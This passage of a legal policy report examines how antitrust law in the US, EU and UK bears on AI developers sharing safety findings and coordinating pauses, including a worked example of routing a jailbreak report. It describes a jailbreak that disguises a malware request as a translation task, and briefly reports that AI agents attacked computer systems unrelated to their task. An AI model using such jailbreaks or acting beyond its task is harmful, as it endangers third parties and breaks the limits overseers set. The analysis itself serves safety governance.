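Plaintiffs can also use public statements as evidence. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the chatbot subscribers built their complaint from executives' public remarks and press reports, without any internal documents. They cite Anthropic's call for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. Executives should therefore describe an exchange precisely, for example by saying it circulates jailbreaks. Employees with doubts about a report should ask a lawyer privately, since confidential requests for legal advice are generally protected from disclosure in court.

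**Later use.** The Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information for nine purposes, including preparing for incidents, assessing their own vulnerabilities, writing internal safety policies and creating training data to close known safety gaps. Sales and marketing are not on the list. If a member learned that a competitor's assistant could leak bank records, it would break the agreement by mentioning this in a sales pitch to the competitor's customers.

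To join the Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It also needs a documented safety record and a clear intention to contribute. Few start-ups could meet the first condition. The Forum plans to try sharing safety information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

Excluding developers from an exchange creates legal risk and resentment. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, accused the leading companies of seeking to set the rules for everyone else and called their plans "a cartel by another name". Gomez competes with those companies and was attacking their request for special treatment, but a start-up that could not get warnings about jailbreaks would have a similar complaint.

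An exchange can give warnings to developers that aren't members. Any developer with a vulnerable model could receive reports if it promised to keep them confidential and could store them securely. The intermediary would explain any refusal in writing and let the developer apply again. A company with weak security could receive a general warning and a fix without the working prompt. A March 2025 brief from the Forum similarly divides the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that developers should keep private.

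### One jailbreak report from discovery to receipt

Suppose a tester at developer A finds that the company's public chatbot will write working malware if the user disguises the request as a translation exercise. The trick works in 17 of the tester's 20 tries.

The tester fills in the exchange's standard form, which has fields for the prompt, its effect, how often it works, whether attackers have used it and how to block it. In the first draft, the tester also mentions that the jailbreak works on a model due for release in March, that two banks have complained, and that the fix will make each answer more expensive to produce. A colleague on the safety team checks the draft against the list of topics and deletes all three details, none of which recipients need for testing their own models.

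If the jailbreak had worked only on the unreleased model, the report could have revealed that A was testing something new even with the model's name deleted. The colleague would have sent the report to A's antitrust lawyer, who might have approved a description of the general technique, with no results.

A sends the report to the intermediary at noon. The staff check it again, remove A's name and send it to the named specialists at every participating developer at the same time. In a group of six companies, the recipients may still guess who sent it, so commercial details need to be removed as well.

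A safety engineer at developer B receives the report an hour later, tries the prompt on B's chatbot and finds that it works. B decides to add a filter that afternoon and records its reasons. Developer C finds that its chatbot already refuses the request, so it does nothing. Neither company has to tell the others what it decided. If B's engineer wants to know whether the trick works in other languages, the intermediary passes the question to A.

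The 2015 cybersecurity sharing law might exempt this report, since the jailbreak produces malware. The companies would have good arguments under the rule of reason even without that exemption.

Most of the ways this could go wrong involve someone adding a commercial detail or suggesting a joint response:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The tester calls a friend at B and they start discussing upcoming models | Someone suggests moving to a private chat or talking off the record | End the conversation, make a note of it and send the report through the exchange |
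| Drafting | The report reveals A's plans | It contains a code name, a future date or a customer's name | Delete the detail, or ask a lawyer if the report makes no sense without it |
| Distribution | The intermediary puts pressure on a recipient | A message says that everyone else has already fixed the problem | Limit messages to technical facts |
| Follow-up meeting | Someone proposes that all the companies switch off their translation features until they have a fix | Phrases such as "can we all agree" | Object aloud, have the lawyer stop the discussion, and record both |
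| Receipt | B's sales staff see the report | It appears in a presentation or on a product team's mailing list | Withdraw it, restrict access and find out who used it |
| Afterwards | B postpones a launch soon after the report arrives, and has no record of its reasons | Executives refer to what other developers are doing | Decide on the basis of B's own tests, and write down the reasons at the time |

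Each company should decide alone whether to switch off its translation feature, because accepting the proposal to switch them all off would be an agreement about products. This applies even though a joint decision might protect the public better than six separate ones.

If a forbidden detail arrives, the recipient should stop anyone from forwarding it, tell its own lawyer and object to the sender in writing. Saying nothing would be riskier, because a plaintiff could argue that the recipient had accepted the information and used it. The recipient should not simply delete the message, because that might later look like destroying evidence. Its lawyer can decide whether the people who read the message need to stay out of related decisions on prices or launches.

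## Recognising when sharing becomes an agreement to slow down

Developers that exchange safety findings can still each decide what to release and when. If they agree to delay, limit or pause their models, they give up that independence, and customers can no longer buy from the company that would have released first. Courts judge most information exchanges under the rule of reason, but they may treat an agreement to hold back models as per se illegal, without considering the developers' reasons for it.

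Limiting output harms customers much as fixing prices does. If the four bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, its price rises even if they never discuss prices. With AI subscriptions, the harm might be to quality instead. If developers agree to delay a better model from March to June, subscribers pay the same fee for the old one in the meantime. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football that Felstead cites, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

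The more carefully companies design a pause, the worse it can look in court. Anthropic has said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The legal-affairs publication Lawfare points out that a pause with such terms may resemble a detailed agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market. A vague promise to be careful would carry less legal risk but be less likely to hold.

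### How an exchange drifts into an agreement

Suppose safety researchers at three developers hold a monthly call about tests of their models' hacking ability. In January they compare test questions. In February developer A's researcher reports a worrying result, and someone asks what A will do. The researcher says A will probably hold the model back until it has a fix. In March B's researcher says B would like to wait too, but can't risk it if C is about to launch. C's researcher replies that C is in no hurry.

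If B then delays its model because of C's reply, a jury could find an understanding between the two, even though nobody on the calls has formally promised anything and all of them may believe they only discussed safety. The question in February was the first mistake, because it moved the conversation from A's test result to A's plans. The March conversation was much more serious, because B made its own decision depend on C's.

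### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for handling models found to have dangerous capabilities. As Felstead describes it, a developer whose model fails a set of safety tests stops training it, stops work on similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work too. They all resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet certain safety thresholds.

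The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what makes the developers stop.

Under **voluntary pausing**, developers promise nothing, though they would face public pressure to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply when each company decides alone, even if five reach the same decision in the same week. But if they have arranged to notify each other of failed tests, a court would judge that arrangement as an information exchange.

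A developer takes a different risk by announcing that it will pause if its competitors do. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a conference call with stock analysts to set out terms for ending a price war with the company's main competitor. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, which can violate the FTC Act even if nobody accepts.

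A pausing agreement is a contract in which developers agree to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures, and to pause when one occurs. This kind of agreement carries the highest risk of per se condemnation, because the contract proves that they agreed and states the restriction on output. The NCRPA's exclusions leave the promise to pause unprotected.

In a mutual auditor arrangement, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. If developer A's model fails a test, the auditor notifies developer B, which must then stop some of its own work. Felstead warns that this could act as a coordinated limit on output, since one company's failed test holds back another's products. The separate contracts may not help much, because a plaintiff could argue that each developer signed only because the others did. But Felstead thinks an independent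 auditor and objective tests could give the developers at least an arguable case for being judged under the rule of reason.

Developers could reduce the risk by changing what they promise the auditor. If each agrees to hold back only its own model when that model fails, and would sign whether or not its competitors did, a plaintiff would find it harder to show that they acted together.

Developers do not violate antitrust law by pausing when a law or regulation requires it, even though customers wait just as long for new models as they would if the developers had agreed among themselves to pause. The law must require the pause, because an official's encouragement gives companies no immunity.

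OpenAI's charter contains a promise that could begin as a unilateral decision and become an agreement. OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. (The charter defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Felstead observes that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but that the other project would presumably have to consent to its help. The two might then have an agreement that takes one competitor out of the market.

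### Whether a safety pause should escape the per se rule

The argument for per se illegality is that companies agreeing to a pause withhold a product customers want, and may together sell most of that product. The per se rule also spares courts from studying every industry's justification. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors argued that the rule should not apply to their maximum fees because judges had little antitrust experience with health care. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, and in *Professional Engineers* it had already refused to make an exception for products that are dangerous to the public.

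Developers who want a court to apply the rule of reason could rely on *NCAA*. The Court did not apply the per se rule there, because college football could not exist without some restraints, such as an agreement among teams on the size of the field.

The comparison with football seems weak because a developer can build and sell a model without its competitors' consent. Developers could also argue that judges lack the experience to condemn safety pauses outright, since no court appears to have ruled on an agreement to hold back AI models after a failed safety test. But in *NCAA* the Court did not rely on judges' inexperience, and a plaintiff would answer that an agreement to sell later is familiar even though the industry is new.

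Developers have a stronger case if the delay is a small part of real joint work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers built a shared store and agreed not to sell each other's main products there. Judge Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when companies combine their efforts productively. Suppose two developers agree to test each other's new models for three weeks and to hold their releases until the tests are over. The delay helps make the testing useful and ends when the testing does. The developers would have a weaker case if they only promised each other to stop training for six months, because that delay would not be part of any joint project.

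A court could also take a middle course called "quick look" review. If anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an arrangement would harm customers, the defendants have to justify it even if the plaintiff hasn't yet proved harm in a carefully defined market.

Even if a court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, developers could still lose, as the NCAA did. They would have to show a benefit to competition, for example that banks will buy AI agents only after a pause has made the agents more secure. A judge might ask why a developer competing for the banks' business wouldn't make its agents secure anyway.

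Based on these precedents, courts would probably apply the per se rule or a quick look to a standalone contract to pause, while a short delay tied to joint testing has a reasonable chance of full review under the rule of reason.

### The carmakers and the smog devices

A past case gives officials reason to suspect that a joint safety programme might conceal an agreement to delay. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution-control devices for cars. The companies had worked together on the problem since the 1950s and shared their patents royalty-free. The government alleged that they had agreed not to compete over the devices and to install them only on dates they had all accepted.

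In its complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government alleged that carmakers agreed in 1961 not to install a device for controlling fumes from the engine's crankcase on cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year. It said that they could have installed the device a year earlier, and that some of them had been willing to. It also alleged that they agreed in 1964 to tell California officials that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers fitted their own controls to 1966 models.

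The companies settled later in 1969 without a trial or an admission of guilt. The decree banned any conspiracy to delay the devices and restricted the exchange of confidential technical information about them. People harmed by the smog gained little. In 1973 a federal appeals court rejected a damages claim by farmers whose crops the smog had harmed, because the alleged conspiracy had not restrained competition in their part of the economy.

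AI developers could repeat this pattern by agreeing on when to install an expensive filter. If they jointly told regulators that a safeguard needs two more years, regulators would find the claim hard to check, because no competitor would be trying to prove it wrong.

The carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard, whereas AI developers who agreed to a pause would delay the dangerous product. The case is therefore stronger evidence against letting companies jointly control when they adopt safety measures than against safety pauses. But a loosely written exemption for "safety coordination" might protect both kinds of agreement.

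### The request for a waiver

Antitrust officials were thinking about collaboration between AI companies months before anyone publicly asked for a waiver in September 2026. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said the division wanted America to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

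On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a plan to slow the improvement of AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
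2. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing meant companies would take enough time to make their models safe, not that they would halt training. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had taken enough time.

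Antitrust law mainly affects coordination between companies, and Amodei called some of that coordination "legally challenging". He thought the government could stay out of the companies' discussions, as long as it granted a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Huamani (2026) quotes the passage in an Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

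It is unclear what legal form such a waiver could take, since customers could still sue even if an agency promised not to. A waiver for conversations might also not protect the limits that the companies agreed on as a result, which carry the greatest legal risk.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed the proposals on the day the essay appeared. Altman also welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

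FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded at an event three days later. He said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he did not name Anthropic. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and saw the regulations as barriers that would protect established companies from newcomers.

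Ferguson's argument is strong against a broad exemption. If safety rules are expensive to follow, start-ups may struggle to enter the market, and existing companies could then coordinate with less fear of being undercut. The argument is weaker against an exemption limited to warnings about specific dangers, especially if start-ups can receive the warnings too.

President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption, Huamani reports. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the administration described the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", a business term for building defences against competitors. Law360 says the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad"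 exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That goes considerably further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Critics of big technology companies were also unsympathetic. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, and called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but say well-structured safety talks are still needed until Washington takes the lead (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

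No waiver appears to have followed by early December. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem if the law itself required companies to slow down.

### The subscribers' suit

The four subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September say the companies made their agreement largely in public, through Amodei's essay and the endorsements that followed it. They say it began in July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

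The alleged harm is that paid subscriptions lose value if models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, but Huamani reports that they object to the "shortcut" of doing so collectively.

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the next day. No formal answer or ruling in the case appears to have become public by early December.

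The plaintiffs may have trouble proving a loss. They sued only six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for a slowdown to make anyone's subscription worse. Damages require an actual injury, but a court can issue an injunction against a threatened one, so an injunction looks more promising at this stage.

#### Why public statements may not be enough

The companies will probably ask the court to dismiss the case under *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). In that case, telephone and internet customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The customers had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they pointed to the telephone companies' similar behaviour and to a public remark by one company's head that competing in another's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right.

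The Supreme Court held that the complaint was inadequate. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct is not enough if each company could have had its own reasons for it. Each telephone company, for instance, might have thought that entering a neighbour's territory would be a poor investment.

The heads of the AI companies could likewise have endorsed Amodei's proposals independently. Each may have feared an accident, hoped for regulation, or wanted to look responsible. Much of what they endorsed required government action, and competitors are allowed to lobby for that together. Judging by the published accounts, they did not commit to a release date, a limit on training, or anything else specific enough for one company to check whether another had complied.

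But the plaintiffs have more than parallel conduct. Amodei asked competitors to coordinate, and three of them responded favourably within a day. The July statement also helps them, because it suggests that a company would be reluctant to slow down without some assurance that its competitors would too.

A plaintiff alleging that developers agreed to slow down could cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a Texas cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors asking them to restrict how cheaper cinemas showed their films. Each letter named all eight as recipients. The distributors accepted the main demands, and the Supreme Court held that they could form a conspiracy by knowingly taking part in a plan, without first agreeing to it among themselves.

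The distributors had changed their contracts, however, while the AI executives had done no more than express support by the time the subscribers sued. On the public statements alone, *Twombly* seems the better fit, and the suit looks weak. It would be much stronger if the plaintiffs found private assurances between the companies, or if the companies began delaying models in ways that made little commercial sense for any of them alone. The plaintiffs may never see the companies' internal messages, because plaintiffs usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can demand such evidence.

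### Signs that a safety team has crossed the line

A safety team is more likely to drift into an agreement than to sign one. Its members can watch for changes in how they and their counterparts talk about release decisions:

- **People discuss plans as well as findings.** Someone asks what a company will do about a test result, and gets an answer.
- **One company's decision depends on another's.** "We'll wait if they wait" is an offer, even in a private chat between friends.
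- **A shared test acquires a consequence.** Researchers can agree that a score above 40% indicates danger. If they agree that nobody will release a model that scores above 40%, they have restricted output.
- **Someone checks whether the others are still waiting.** Companies have little reason to monitor one another's delays unless they expect one another to comply.
- **A company feels it must justify a launch to its competitors.** The others complain that it has let them down or broken ranks.
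- **An internal memo cites a competitor's assurance.** The stated reason for holding back a model is that another developer has promised to do the same.

Discussing plans is a warning sign that the conversation has gone too far. If any of the other signs appear, the companies may already have an agreement, and the team should stop contact and call an antitrust lawyer before its company makes another release decision.

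Leaving the conversation quietly may not be enough. In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court said that a company can show it has withdrawn from a conspiracy by acting against the conspiracy's aims and making this known in a way likely to reach the other members. The lawyer may therefore write to tell the other developers that the company will make its own decisions. The company can still delay its model if its own tests justify doing so.

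## Sharing across borders under European and British competition law

No US protection binds a foreign authority, so an NCRPA notification, a business review letter and the exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law have no force in the European Union or the UK. Developers that sell in the EU must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, even if they hold every meeting in the United States. EU law applies to an agreement made abroad if the companies carry it out in the EU, or if its effects there are immediate, substantial and foreseeable.

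The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Customers can sue in national courts, but they recover only their actual loss, not the triple damages available in the United States. A developer therefore has more to fear from regulators in Europe and more from private plaintiffs in the United States.

### What Article 101 prohibits

Article 101 covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. The rules of a body such as the Frontier Model Forum could count as decisions of an association.

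An arrangement can restrict competition by object or by effect. Restrictions by object, such as price fixing, are so harmful by nature that the Commission does not have to prove any effect on the market. This category works much like the American per se rule. To prove a restriction by effect, the Commission has to compare competition in the market with what it would have been without the arrangement.

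Even a company that has restricted competition has a defence if it can prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Each restriction is indispensable to those benefits.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
- The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Unlike under the per se rule, this defence is in principle available even for restrictions by object. In practice it rarely saves a cartel.

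The condition about consumers is hard to apply to the gravest AI risks, because "consumers" means the companies' customers and later purchasers rather than the public at large. But the Commission is somewhat more flexible than American courts. For sustainability agreements, it accepts benefits to society at large if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers. Developers could argue by analogy that chatbot users, like everyone else, benefit from preventing an engineered epidemic. They would still need evidence of the benefit's size, which is hard to produce for a disaster that has not happened.

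Article 101 does not apply to conduct that legislation requires. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already turned much of what Amodei wanted into law in August 2025. Under those rules, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the Commission. But the rules do not require developers to share this information with one another, so a developer that sends the same incident report to a competitor is still subject to Article 101.

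### How the Commission judges information exchange

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), an exchange of commercially sensitive information between competitors restricts competition by object if it can remove uncertainty about how and when they will change their conduct. Past examples include exchanges of future prices, production capacity and, in the car emissions case, future product characteristics that matter to consumers. Exchanges about future product characteristics are the main concern for developers who share test results on unreleased models.

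The Commission says that non-confidential technical matters, such as standards or health and safety, are generally not sensitive. A published jailbreak fits this description. An unpublished one is confidential, but developers can argue that it reveals nothing about a competitor's commercial plans.

The guidelines also support sharing information about the accounts of people who abuse models. The Commission gives the example of online marketplaces that share data about sellers of counterfeit goods, which helps each marketplace protect its customers. It also accepts that financial companies may share a database to assess new customers, though it warns against denying or delaying competitors' access. In 2022 it dealt with a complaint of this kind about a database run by an association of Irish insurers, whose participants had 98% of the market. A shared list of abusive accounts would carry less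 risk if any developer could join on fair and published terms. Developers would also have to comply with European data protection law, which the guidelines do not change.

#### When one disclosure is enough

In the United States, a one-way warning from one developer to another is probably not an agreement. European law is stricter. If a company receives sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market, the Commission presumes that it used the information. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's highest court applied this presumption to mobile operators after a single meeting about what they paid their dealers.

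The recipient can avoid the presumption by objecting clearly or by reporting the disclosure to the authorities. It can also try to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that nobody read the email. These responses work well for an unwanted price list but badly for a safety warning, because the recipient wants to use the warning. The sender therefore needs to remove commercial details from the warning before sending it.

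The same reasoning can apply to public statements. The European Commission advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. A developer that publicly offered to pause if its competitors did would go against that advice. The endorsements of Amodei's essay were much less specific than such an offer.

Companies can reduce the risk with a "clean team", a small group that is bound to secrecy and not involved in commercial operations, or with a trustee, an independent third party that collects and combines the information. The Commission also recommends agendas, minutes and a competition lawyer at meetings. An American exchange that already takes these precautions would need to change few of its procedures, though its members would need to be more careful about informal messages.

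### The exemption for research and development

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) exempts some joint research from Article 101. It defines research much as the NCRPA does, including theoretical analysis, experimentation and the technical testing of products. The two laws differ in most other respects.

| | NCRPA | EU research exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What companies gain | The rule of reason and, if they notify, a limit of actual damages | Freedom from Article 101's prohibition |
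| Filing | Needed for the limit on damages | Not needed |
| Market share | No limit | Competitors may have no more than 25% between them when they make the agreement |
| Results | No duty to share them among members | Every member must have full access to the final results |
| A promise to limit output | Probably loses protection only for that promise | Usually removes the exemption from the whole agreement |

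The market-share limit excludes most collaborations between leading developers. Two developers with 20% and 10% of sales would together exceed it. An agreement over the limit can still be lawful, but the companies have to assess for themselves whether it restricts competition and, if so, whether it meets the four conditions.

The limit does not apply to research that is not yet closely related to a particular product, so a long-term study of why AI models deceive people might be exempt. But the limit does apply if the results could improve products that the members already sell in competition with each other, and the Commission could say this about almost any research on chatbots.

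An exchange of test results may not qualify for the exemption even if the developers are small. It covers joint or paid-for research that leads to a product or technology, and two companies that only send each other scores have not developed anything together. They would have a better case if they jointly built a new test and used the scores to improve it.

### The carmakers who agreed not to compete on clean air

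In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million over technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*.

The cleaning system injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a bigger tank of AdBlue can use more of it or travel further between refills. The carmakers agreed on tank sizes, ranges between refills and an estimate of average AdBlue consumption, as the law firm Bristows explains in *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act*. Their conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

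The Commission objected that each carmaker now knew the others would not try to clean the exhaust better than the law required. EUbusiness reports that the Commission called cleaning beyond the legal requirement "over-fulfilment". The Commission treated the carmakers' conduct as a restriction by object because it limited technical development, and did not need to show that the cars broke emissions limits.

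The Commission had never before called collusion on technical development a cartel, and it reduced every fine by 20% because the theory was new, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). BMW paid €372.8 million instead of about €466 million. AI developers could not expect the same reduction now that the theory is established.

BMW Group says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes, and that the Commission recognised this. The Commission still fined the company, so a developer that joins a plan to limit safeguards may be liable even if it quietly installs better ones.

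The case resembles the American carmakers' case of 1969, but the Commission also explained what the companies could lawfully do together. In a guidance letter, it raised no concerns about a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, common quality standards for the fluid, or a joint software platform for controlling the dose, according to the law firm Ashurst. None of these stopped a carmaker from selling a cleaner car than its competitors.

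By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on a standard form for reporting jailbreaks, or build filtering software together while each decides how strict to make its own filter. They could not agree to block only the dangerous requests that the law requires them to block, even if stricter filters annoy customers.

#### Agreeing on a higher standard

An agreement to do more than the law requires is easier to defend. The Commission has created a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards, such as a promise to phase out a polluting material. Competitors are unlikely to breach competition law if they develop the standard openly, let others use it, put no pressure on outsiders to comply, exchange no unnecessary sensitive information, and remain free to adopt a higher standard. In addition, either the participants must have no more than 20% of the market, or the standard must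 not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, writes that this is the only safe harbour of its kind and that Europe has no waiver to grant because Brussels abolished individual exemptions in 2004. This is nearly right, but the Commission can still declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. It does not appear to have used this power. The Commission says in its guidelines that an ordinary technical standard will normally be lawful if anyone can help write it, nobody has to follow it, and access is fair.

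Developers could use that route for a voluntary safety test. Neither route would suit a joint pause, because the Commission does not consider an agreement that limits output to be a sustainability standard, and a promise to hold back models is more than a technical standard.

### Asking for guidance in Brussels and London

Companies can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter under a notice it revised in October 2022. The question must be new or unresolved, the answer must be useful beyond the case, and the Commission must be able to give it without further fact-finding. The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. In July 2025 it issued letters about port operators' plan to buy electric equipment and about carmakers negotiating patent licences together.

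An exchange of AI safety findings seems new and important enough to qualify for a guidance letter from the European Commission. The developers would have to describe the exchange in detail, and the Commission publishes its letters. A letter does not bind national courts, so a customer could still sue.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition Act 1998 contains a prohibition very similar to Article 101, and a separate research exemption with the same 25% limit. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the prohibition and can publish a short opinion on a novel question of wide interest, though it appears to have done so rarely.

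The CMA is much more welcoming to companies that want to protect the environment. Under guidance it published in October 2023, they can discuss a proposed agreement with its staff. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies resolve them, it will not fine them for the agreement, provided they disclosed the relevant facts. It publishes a summary of its answer so that others can learn from it. The Fairtrade Foundation, which wanted supermarkets to cooperate in buying Fairtrade coffee, cocoa and bananas, was one of the first to receive an answer.

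For agreements to fight climate change, the CMA also counts benefits to all UK consumers, including people who never buy the product. This guidance doesn't cover AI safety, but a similar approach would let developers get an answer before they start and rely on the benefit to people who have never used a chatbot.

The second feature would be harder to copy. Companies can estimate how many tonnes of carbon an agreement will save and compare the figure with national targets, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a shared test result lowers the chance of an engineered epidemic. The CMA could avoid this problem by starting with the informal discussions and limiting them to information exchanges, which need less justification than promises to delay a product. The CMA could not protect developers from private suits in Britain or from enforcement by the Commission.

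The two authorities may also exchange information, so developers that approach both should give them the same account. The European Commission says the EU and the UK have signed their first agreement devoted to cooperation on competition since Britain left the EU.

### What European officials said in 2026

European officials spoke more about preserving competition in AI than about cooperation on safety. In March, Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, had investigators "looking at the entire AI stack", from cloud computing to the distribution of chatbots (Hirst and Crofts, 2026, *AI stack sees EU plot intervention at almost all levels*). At a Brussels conference in June, she said enforcement should ensure that new entrants can challenge established companies, according to MLex (2026).

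A Law360 headline summarizes the EU antitrust chief's position as the view that competition mitigates risk, and the article reports that the chief also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Developers who want to slow down together argue almost the opposite, that competition makes them hurry. Both can be true, because customers can judge only some kinds of safety.

No European official appears to have said publicly whether developers may share test results. The Commission's interest in new entrants suggests it would look closely at an exchange open only to the largest companies.

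### A transatlantic exchange of test results

Suppose developer A in California has 30% of European sales of advanced chatbots, and developer B in Paris has 5%. They sign a contract to test each other's next models for the ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to share the results.

In the United States, they have a good argument that the NCRPA protects their contract, and B's nationality does not matter because they plan no joint production.

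None of this helps them in Europe. Their combined market share of 35% is above the limit for the research exemption, so they have to check whether sharing each item complies with Article 101. The ratings below are estimates, since no court in either place appears to have ruled on such an exchange.

| What A and B share | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring method | Low risk | Low risk, because they reveal no product plans |
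| A warning about a dangerous training technique | Low risk if it omits future products | Low to moderate, because even a one-way warning can count |
| The score of an unreleased model | Moderate to high, under the rule of reason | High if the score reveals a product characteristic that customers care about |
| A launch date | High | High, and possibly a restriction by object |
| A promise to delay | Very high, and possibly illegal per se | Very high, and probably a restriction by object |

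The scores are harder to assess. Few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens, so A and B can argue that a biological score is not the kind of product characteristic the Commission had in mind. That argument would fail for a coding score, because customers care about coding ability. Even a biological score may reveal the model's general capability and that its launch is near.

A and B could appoint an independent laboratory as trustee. It would test both models, tell each developer only its own score, and warn both if it found a danger that both models probably had. If B needed to know how serious A's result was, the laboratory could tell a clean team at B that has no say in launches. The arrangement would also strengthen their case in the United States and Britain. Its main drawback is that the people at B who understand the danger best could not help decide whether to release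 the model.

Suppose A's researcher instead emails the full score to B, and B postpones its launch a week later. In the United States, a plaintiff would have to show that A and B had agreed on something. In Europe, if the score was commercially sensitive, the Commission could presume that B used it and treat the postponement as the conduct needed to establish a concerted practice. B's best defence would be a dated record showing that it postponed because of its own test results.

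## Bills that would widen the protection

Congress could settle some of these questions under US law by passing a new exemption. The main proposal is the Schiff–Banks bill, formally the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would let competitors exchange information about the most serious AI risks. It would also protect agreements to delay their models, which neither the NCRPA nor the 2015 cybersecurity sharing law does.

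### What the bill would exempt

Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the exemption applies only to cooperation on a covered risk, which means the potential for any of these things to happen:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
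2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
4. AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
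6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

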